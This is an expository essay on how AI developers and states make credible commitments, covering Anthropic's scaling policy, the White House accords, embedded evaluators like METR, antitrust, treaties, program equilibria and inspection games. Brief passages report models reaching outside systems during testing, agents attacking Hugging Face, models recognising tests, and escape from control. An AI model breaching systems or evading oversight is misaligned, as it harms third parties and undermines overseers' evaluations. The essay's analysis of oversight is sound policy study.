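Suppose a company can produce copies of a program at no cost. A thousand keen customers would pay up to $100 each, and a thousand casual ones would pay up to $40. If the company could bind itself to charge $100 forever, it would sell to the keen customers and earn $100,000. But once they had bought the program, the company would want to cut the price to $40 for everyone else. Suppose it can do so after a year, and that people value a gain next year at 90 percent of the same gain today. A keen customer who waits saves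 $60 next year, which is worth $54 now, so he will pay at most $46 today. The company then earns $46,000 this year and $40,000 next year, which together are worth $82,000 today, or $18,000 less than if it could bind itself to the $100 price.

If the company could change its price every week, customers would lose almost nothing by waiting, and even the keen ones would pay little more than $40. Coase conjectured that a seller who can cut prices very quickly, and whose customers vary in the most they will pay, down to the cost of production, will have to sell at close to that cost almost immediately. Economists later proved this idea, known as the Coase conjecture, under certain conditions.

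The seller can avoid this problem by leasing the product or guaranteeing refunds. If the company promises to refund early customers the difference if the price ever falls, a cut from $100 to $40 would bring in $40,000 but cost $60,000 in refunds. The guarantee works because it gives a thousand people a claim to money that a court will enforce. A developer that promises not to release a dangerous model faces a similar temptation, since releasing it may look worthwhile every month afterwards. But usually nobody has a comparable claim against the developer if it breaks its promise.

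### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented test of an AI company's ability to bind itself is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The first version, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If tests showed that a model had a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to people trying to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter level of safeguards. It committed to pause training more powerful models or delay their release if it could not adopt those safeguards in time. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless developer pushing the world towards an imminent catastrophe.

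The policy did change the company's behaviour. Anthropic (2026) says the need to comply pushed it to build better classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic put the third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the policy's first version.

Anthropic also kept adjusting the terms, and it records the changes in a public log. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six in version 2.0, in October 2024. Under the same version, a model's showing some ability to copy itself and operate independently would lead to further evaluation rather than automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month the third level came into effect, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from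 the attackers that level had to keep out. Although the company called this revision minor and the three-day delay hardly endangered anyone, Anthropic itself decided in each case what its promise required.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the core of its policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demanding safety standards are now recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short of a fixed standard, but it publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves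 out important information.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that the capability levels it had set in advance turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might have been unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

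Critics said that Anthropic had broken a promise, and its own documents partly support this. The summary of version 2.0 restated a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause is needed because rivals may carry on, so one that lapses when they do gives little reassurance. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Two weeks before the change, it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automating AI research.

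In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly and before reaching the highest levels. It says it rejected the option of defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. The old promise had also included an exception since version 2.0, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Pausing alone may also have been a bad idea, since a developer that holds back while a rival races gets the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. But if dropping the promise was the best choice in 2026, the promise was not credible in 2023, even if the company made it sincerely.

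Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

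### What remains of the commitment

An appendix to version 3.0 still ties Anthropic's conduct to that of its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay development if necessary. If only one competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay development.

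This resembles restraint in a stag hunt and is a simple case of a promise that depends on what others do. However, the appendix contains no promise to delay if one competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Little binds Anthropic to its policy, judging by the four questions from the opening section. The policy's terms depend on judgments about capability and risk, which are much harder to establish than the price of a house. Under Version 3.0, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Within six weeks, Anthropic had to clarify that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress, not researchers' productivity.

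Employees are best placed to see a breach because most of them receive the complete risk reports, while outsiders normally see only the edited version. Employees can also report suspected violations anonymously. If a violation is confirmed, Anthropic takes corrective action internally and must tell its board, but it owes nobody compensation. It could still lose staff and public trust. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that such pressure is strong. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Recruits could likewise punish Anthropic by turning it down, but only if they saw a change it made as a betrayal.

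Anthropic can undo its own policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Unlike a country leaving an arms treaty, the company does not have to give advance notice.

### Promises at the White House

A wider test began in 2023, when the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments. The commitments included testing models before release, marking AI-generated content, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. By the summer of 2024, sixteen companies had signed.

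In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into specific actions and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average company scored a little over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

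The scores measure what outsiders could confirm, and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret, so those zeros do not show that eleven companies left their models unprotected. A company that publishes a lot about weak safeguards may also score higher than it deserves. Wang and colleagues reasonably concluded that companies should disclose how they are meeting their commitments in a form that others can check. Vague wording made checking harder, because a promise to invest in security does not specify how much investment is enough.

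President Trump obtained a new set of promises on 29 September 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models had reached outside computer systems during testing. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord provides for four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced, or "frontier", models should monitor them for dangerous abilities and keep them from entering other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company acts on them.

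The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by making outside checking part of the promise. But it creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Its controls cover how companies manage their models but do not limit how quickly companies develop new ones. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

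### Evaluators inside the company

Earlier that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) had proposed a way to make such promises easier to check. It argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. The plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts with about the same access as employees. It then calls for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and for governments to seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks.

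Outside testers had usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why this can miss the greatest dangers. A model may do damage while the company is still using it internally. Apollo points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, long before any final test could have caught the problem. Safety also depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, and Apollo warns that models may recognise when they are being tested. Apollo has an interest in the proposal for embedded evaluators, since it wants to become one.

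Anthropic gave this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the team had six members, with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design, but METR may say publicly whether it considers the removals justified.

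METR published its first results under the new arrangement on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models from July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating research. An outside body had thus seen confidential evidence and publicly disagreed with the company on an important point.

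However, the public could not judge the disagreement for itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between sharing evidence and helping rivals in arms control, and METR acted roughly as the neutral inspector they suggested.

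*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the evaluators could add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of 2. In the confidential version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. With an estimate so close to 2, the company's wording could determine whether readers thought its research speed had doubled.

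Critics doubt that evaluators can restrain a company that invited them in. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

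This criticism is strongest on enforcement. A bank supervisor acts for a regulator that can impose penalties, while METR can only publish what it finds. Still, publication has some value as a commitment device. Anthropic could end the arrangement, but METR's departure would warn the public, and a company with something to hide would find the evaluators harder to mislead than newspaper readers. Evaluators can make a company's factual claims more believable, such as whether a training run took place or a safeguard was working, but they can't impose consequences serious enough to deter the company from changing its plans.

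Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different difficulty. Researchers have no settled way of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to check. Even an evaluator with complete access may therefore be unable to tell whether a company has kept its promise of low risk. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Evaluators could confirm such a slowdown more easily than a claim about risk, especially if the company first stated exactly what it would slow and by how much.

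### Charters, trusts and public benefit status

A company can try to bind its managers more firmly by changing who controls it. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. This protects directors who accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it doesn't force them to. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests, and a majority of shareholders can vote to give up the status.

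The Long-Term Benefit Trust goes further. Anthropic designed it in 2023 so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of the board. These directors should be less tempted by profit. But unlike the English Crown's lenders, who had allies in Parliament, the people endangered by AI have no say in choosing the trustees. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Even trustees who cared only about safety might have approved version 3.0, if they agreed that pausing alone would do more harm than good.

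OpenAI's history shows how a formal power can fail in practice. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Within five days Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not make the staff stay, and without them it would have had little left to control. OpenAI's business has since become a public benefit corporation too, and the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint its directors.

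In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggests that the promise might typically apply once the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how likely they are to succeed, so it could always find a reason to keep competing.

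### When restraint is illegal

A court may also punish rival companies for keeping an agreement to slow down together. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges generally treat a bare agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal, without asking whether it did any good.

Competitors cannot automatically justify an agreement under antitrust law by citing safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies can probably set common safety standards and warn each other about flaws in their models with less legal risk than if they agreed on how fast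 to improve their products, which would be much closer to a restriction on output. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

If the agreement is illegal, neither company can ask a court to enforce it. Companies then have to rely on self-enforcing agreements, as states do, but they also risk prosecution if the agreement works. Policies that each company adopts on its own, like Anthropic's appendix on competitors, are legally safer because nobody else has to agree to them. A government can remove the legal obstacle by imposing the limit itself or by granting an exemption. Congress granted an exemption in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which let the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and protected the participants from antitrust claims.

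### Making a published policy binding

California has taken a step towards giving companies' safety policies legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

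This gives someone outside the company a right to enforce its policy, which the Responsible Scaling Policy alone does not. But the developer still writes most of the terms. It can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it can choose obligations it would have met anyway, as Downs and colleagues suspected of states that sign shallow treaties. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a goal in the Responsible Scaling Policy does not become binding just because Anthropic has published it. The maximum penalty for one violation is only 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered, which could easily be less than the profit from releasing a valuable model early.

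In his November essay, Amodei proposes federal legislation with stronger terms. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the law applied to all American developers, none would lose ground to another by complying, though they might still lose ground to foreign rivals.

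Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, the news outlet Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act does not itself set binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. This would answer part of Gyges's objection, because the companies could not dismiss them. The act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

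## Promises that take effect only if others make them

Parties without a common lawmaker can get part of the effect of a binding law by making their promises conditional on each other's. In the opening game, A can promise to slow down on the condition that B makes the same promise, so A doesn't risk being the only one to hold back. B may still be tempted to cheat once both promises are in force. Anthropic's appendix on competitors also uses conditional promises, although Anthropic chose the conditions by itself.

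### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a promise to contribute that lapses unless enough other people contribute too. Many crowdfunding sites use these contracts, returning backers' money if a project misses its target. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains the idea with the example of a town that must build a dike before a river floods.

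| One resident's payoff | The others don't help | The others help |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays at home** | 0 | 950 |
| **Helps** | −100 | 900 |

A resident has two reasons to stay at home. If the others don't help, his work is wasted, and if they do, he can enjoy the dike without working. The mayor could announce that work will start only if enough volunteers turn up. A resident who volunteers when too few others do would then get 0 instead of −100, but he would still do better by leaving the work to others. If the mayor announces instead that work will start only if everyone agrees to help, a resident who refuses gets 0 whatever the others do. Agreeing gets him 900 if everyone else agrees and 0 if anyone doesn't, so he is never worse off agreeing than refusing.

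Even so, the town may not get its dike. If walking to the town hall to sign up is a slight nuisance, a resident who expects somebody else to refuse will stay at home. If everyone expects this, nobody signs. Tabarrok proposes that if the plan fails, the sponsor should pay a small bonus to everyone who signed. With a bonus of 10, a resident who signs gets 10 rather than 0 if somebody else refuses, and 900 rather than 0 if everyone else signs. Signing is then the best choice whatever a resident expects others to do, so everyone signs and the sponsor never pays the bonus.

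*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested such bonuses on students in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project that was worth between 20 and 100 to each member. Without a bonus, groups funded 43.5 percent of the projects. This rose to 60.5 percent when contributors to a failed project received an extra 20 percent of what they had pledged, and to 67.0 percent when only pledges made in the first minute earned the bonus. The difference between the two bonus schemes could have been due to chance. Even with the early bonus, about a third of the projects failed, although every project was worth more to its group than it cost. Unlike Tabarrok's residents, the students could pledge any amount, so they could still try to leave most of the cost to others.

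A crowdfunding site collects the pledged money once a project reaches its target. But governments that pledge restraint can still break their promise after a conditional treaty takes effect, so the treaty needs some way to make them comply.

### The test ban and its 44 states

Most treaties with many members take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them. Some also require ratification by particular states, or by states that together account for enough of the problem. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify it, the others could not reach 55 percent without Russia, which gave Russia bargaining power. Russia ratified a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into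 the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in 2005.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has a stricter condition. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, but it will take effect only 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these were the members of the negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. The list therefore covered the states most likely to be able to build a bomb, and no listed state would have to give up testing for good while another listed state remained free to test.

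Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a statement from the organisation preparing to run the treaty. But only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify before it can take effect have done so. *History of the Treaty*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office, lists the other nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India objected to this condition during the negotiations, calling it unprecedented, but the condition gave India a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

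If an agreement takes effect only when everyone joins, any one party can block it. Suppose each of the 44 states independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying. The chance that all 44 would ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent. If any 40 were enough, the chance would be about 93 percent, but the states left out might be the ones that mattered most.

In practice, states' decisions to ratify depend on one another. The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification in 1999. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. Other states have also linked their decisions to that of the United States. A reluctant government can even sign such a treaty without giving up much, if it expects another state to keep the treaty from taking effect.

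Even without the test ban treaty in force, only North Korea has openly exploded a nuclear device since 1998. States can resume testing if a rival does, and a large explosion is hard to hide, so much of this restraint may be self-enforcing. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but no state can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty until it takes effect. The restraint is under strain. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of having tested already, which both deny.

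### Programs that read each other

Conditional promises can also fail because they refer to each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to do whatever the other does, they could keep their promises by both holding back or by both racing, so the promises don't determine which they will do.

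Kalai and colleagues avoid circularity by making each promise depend on the other side's promise rather than its action. For example, a shop can promise to match any price printed in a competitor's advertisement. Once both advertisements are published, anyone can work out what each shop will charge.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) formalized this idea using computer programs. Each player submits a program that chooses an action for them and can read the other player's program. Both players can submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise.

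Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section once, and both submit this program. The texts match, so both programs hold back and each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, even a program that differs by one character, A's program races. B then gets 1 by racing or 0 by holding back, instead of 3. A is in the same position, so neither player gains by changing its program. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. In the ordinary game, racing is better for B whatever A does, but here changing B's program also changes what A's program does.

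With more than two players, each program compares its own text with all the others. If one player submits a different text, the remaining programs choose the actions that hold that player to the lowest payoff they can impose. Two programs that always race are also an equilibrium, since neither player could gain by replacing only its own.

Kalai and colleagues proved that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a set of conditional commitment devices that can support every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. The devices are voluntary, meaning a player can always choose to act without one. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it, but this one requires the parties to play only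 once.

Some of these outcomes require a lottery. Two parents who both want custody of a child might toss a coin, but they would need to trust whoever tossed it. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each player submit a sealed number, 1 or 2. One player wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they don't. A player who picks at random has an even chance of winning whatever the other does. Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, which limits the outcomes they can achieve. In one game that Kalai and colleagues analyse, the best equal outcome with separate randomisation gives each player a payoff of 3⅛, while a joint lottery gives each 5.

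### When the texts differ

Requiring identical text is fragile. If two programmers had the same intention but named a variable differently, their programs would race against each other, so the players would have to agree on every character in advance. Two governments that drafted their laws in different languages could never meet the condition.

A program could instead run a simulation of the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and they never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking. In the prisoner's dilemma, it works as follows:

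1. With a small probability ε, such as 0.05, the program holds back at once.
2. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it.
3. It then does whatever the simulated program did.

When two such programs play each other, the first usually simulates the second, which may simulate the first in turn, and so on. At each step there is a 5 percent chance that the program holds back without running a simulation, so the chain ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain holds back, and each earlier one copies the choice of the program it simulated. Both players therefore hold back, even if their programs are written in different languages.

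If B submits a program that holds back with probability *q* when it meets A's program, A's program holds back with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. With the payoffs in the table, B's expected payoff is 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*. As long as ε is below two thirds, this rises with *q* and reaches its maximum of 3 when B always holds back. With ε at 0.05, a program that always races earns an average of 1.15. It gains from racing in the 5 percent of cases in which A's program holds back regardless of what B's program does, but it loses far more in the rest.

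The method is harder to use with three players because each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more. The simulations multiply faster than they stop unless each program has at least a one-half chance of holding back without simulating the others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) solves this problem by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers, which also lets them reach the full range of outcomes in the folk theorem. Without shared randomness, simulation can't reach all of those outcomes, even with two players.

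Other researchers have designed programs that hold back if they find a proof that the other program will hold back against them, and race otherwise. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs find the proofs and cooperate if they can search long enough, even though each seems to need to prove first what the other can prove about it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of such programs into a form that a computer can check.

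### Language models as players

These results assume carefully designed programs. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now read and write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first showed models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would hold back in all ten rounds against a partner that always held back. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and still 84 percent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

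Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. The programs played ten rounds in each of ten stages, and each copy could read its opponent's latest program before writing its own next one. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times, with both the prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents, and every type did best against the honest ones.

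The researchers also calculated which types would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the copies told only to maximise their score took over.

The experiments are weaker evidence about conditional commitments than they may seem, because the programs met for ten rounds at a time and could cooperate by copying the opponent's last move, as people do in repeated games. They relied much less on reading the opponent's code after the first stage. Models have become much better at programming since then, but even a model that reads code perfectly learns only what the code it is shown will do.

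### From programs to governments and companies

Duclaux and colleagues suggest that company bylaws and national constitutions can serve as programs. But Tennenholtz's computer runs exactly the text that the players submit, while a company's directors can publish one rule and follow another. If a player could secretly replace its program after the other player had read it, it would choose one that always raced, and the game would be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma again. Code that holds money can guarantee that a payment follows the published rule, but it can't make anyone switch off a data centre.

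Statutes come closer, because they are public and officials have to follow them until the legislature changes them. Several American states have passed a law that would give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate with the most votes nationwide. It takes effect only when states with a majority of the electoral votes have enacted it in substantially the same form. The word "substantially" allows small differences in wording, but somebody then has to judge whether two laws are similar enough. American courts could settle such a dispute between states, but no court could reliably settle one between the United States and China.

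The parties must also be able to observe whatever their promises depend on. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information about each other. If the programs learn nothing about each other, the only possible outcomes are the equilibria of the ordinary game. In their calculations for the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation. But transparency may also expose secrets, as it did in arms control. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proposes devices that reveal a player's private information only if the other player's device meets certain conditions, which might make each side more willing to be transparent.

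The folk theorem also leaves the parties much to bargain over. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 0, each player can secure at least 1 by racing. One possible equilibrium is a lottery in which A races while B holds back with probability two thirds, and both hold back otherwise. A then expects 3⅔, while B expects 1, which is what B would get with no agreement. A could publish a device that accepts only this deal, making its conditional promise closer to a threat.

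Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to choosing among the many contracts in an estate agent's office, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think that non-binding talks beforehand will often be enough for the parties to settle on a contract. *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for language models, uses a more formal procedure in which each model drafts a contract and the models then vote on which drafts they would accept. To use this procedure, rival governments would first have to agree on the voting rules.

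### Three companies and a pause

Suppose three AI companies are each considering a pause in training more powerful models. Each company's payoff depends on how many of the other two pause.

| The other two companies | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 3 | 4 |
| **One pauses** | 0 | 2 |
| **Neither pauses** | 0 | 1 |

Each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so all three race and get 1 each. If each promises to stop once the other two have stopped, every company waits for the others and the pause never begins. The promise has to depend on signatures instead. Each company could pledge to stop on 1 March if both of the others have signed the same pledge by 1 February.

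If all three sign and keep their word, each gets 3. If any of them refuses, no pledge takes effect and each gets 1. A company can't gain by leaving the pause to the other two, because its refusal would free them to race. Suppose signing costs 0.1 in legal fees and management time. A company should sign if it sees more than a 5 percent chance that both others will. If a government also offered a bonus of 0.2 to any company whose pledge failed to take effect, signing would be best whatever the others did.

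Once the pause begins, however, each company could gain 1 by secretly racing. The pledge could let the others resume racing as soon as they discovered this. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and the pause is due to last ten months. A company that keeps its word gets 30. One that cheats from the start gets 4 a month until the others find out and 1 a month after that, so it gets more than 30 only if they take at least seven months to find out. But a company that starts cheating near the end might never face a response, so the pledge would need a penalty that outlasted the pause. And if a few months of secret progress could permanently decide the race, the threat of resuming would not deter anyone.

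False alarms would also be a problem. If each of three companies had a 2 percent chance every month of being wrongly accused, and any accusation ended the pause, the pause would have only about a 48 percent chance (0.98³⁶) of lasting a year, even if nobody cheated. The companies could investigate each accusation before resuming, but a real cheat would use the extra time to get further ahead.

With a fourth company, the other three would face a choice like the one the test ban's negotiators faced. Requiring the fourth company's signature would let it block the pause or demand something in return for signing, while leaving it out would let it race ahead during the pause. The three could agree that the pause would lapse if any outsider crossed a set compute threshold. They would then need a way to know how much computing the outsider was doing, which the pledge would not oblige it to disclose.

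## How much inspection deters cheating

A company deciding whether to secretly break the three-company pause would weigh the immediate gain against the chance that the others would find out. No inspection system finds everything, and every extra visit costs money and may expose secrets, so negotiators need some idea of how much inspection is enough. Game theorists began studying this problem during the disarmament talks of the early 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their results and later applications to accounting, insurance and pollution control.

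### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a party that cheats gains *G* if inspectors miss the cheating and loses *L* if they catch it, compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is *q*, cheating is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* on average. Inspection deters cheating when this value is negative, which happens when *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If a secret training run would earn a company $3 billion and getting caught would cost it $1 billion, the chance of detection has to be above 75 percent to deter it. If getting caught would cost $9 billion, a chance above 25 percent is enough. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for patchy inspection. But governments have few penalties they would be willing to use against a powerful rival, and if the gain from cheating is 20 times the loss from getting caught, inspectors have to catch more than 95 percent of violations.

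The relevant *q* is the probability that every step needed to punish the cheat succeeds. Suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance of visiting the right site, an 80 percent chance of recognising what they find there, and a 50 percent chance of persuading their governments to act. The chance of punishment is then 20 percent, so the penalty has to be more than four times the gain.

### Why both sides gamble

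The threshold does not explain why anyone would keep paying for inspections that never find anything. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) illustrates this problem with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Checking every passenger would waste money because everyone would buy a ticket, but if inspectors stopped checking, nobody would buy one and checks would become worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, inspectors check at random and passengers buy tickets at random.

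Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the company €1.50. A passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check is 3/60, or 5 percent. The company is indifferent between checking and not checking when 1.50/60 of the passengers, or 2.5 percent, have no ticket. A higher fare would increase checks but not dodging, because dodging depends only on the fine and the cost of a check.

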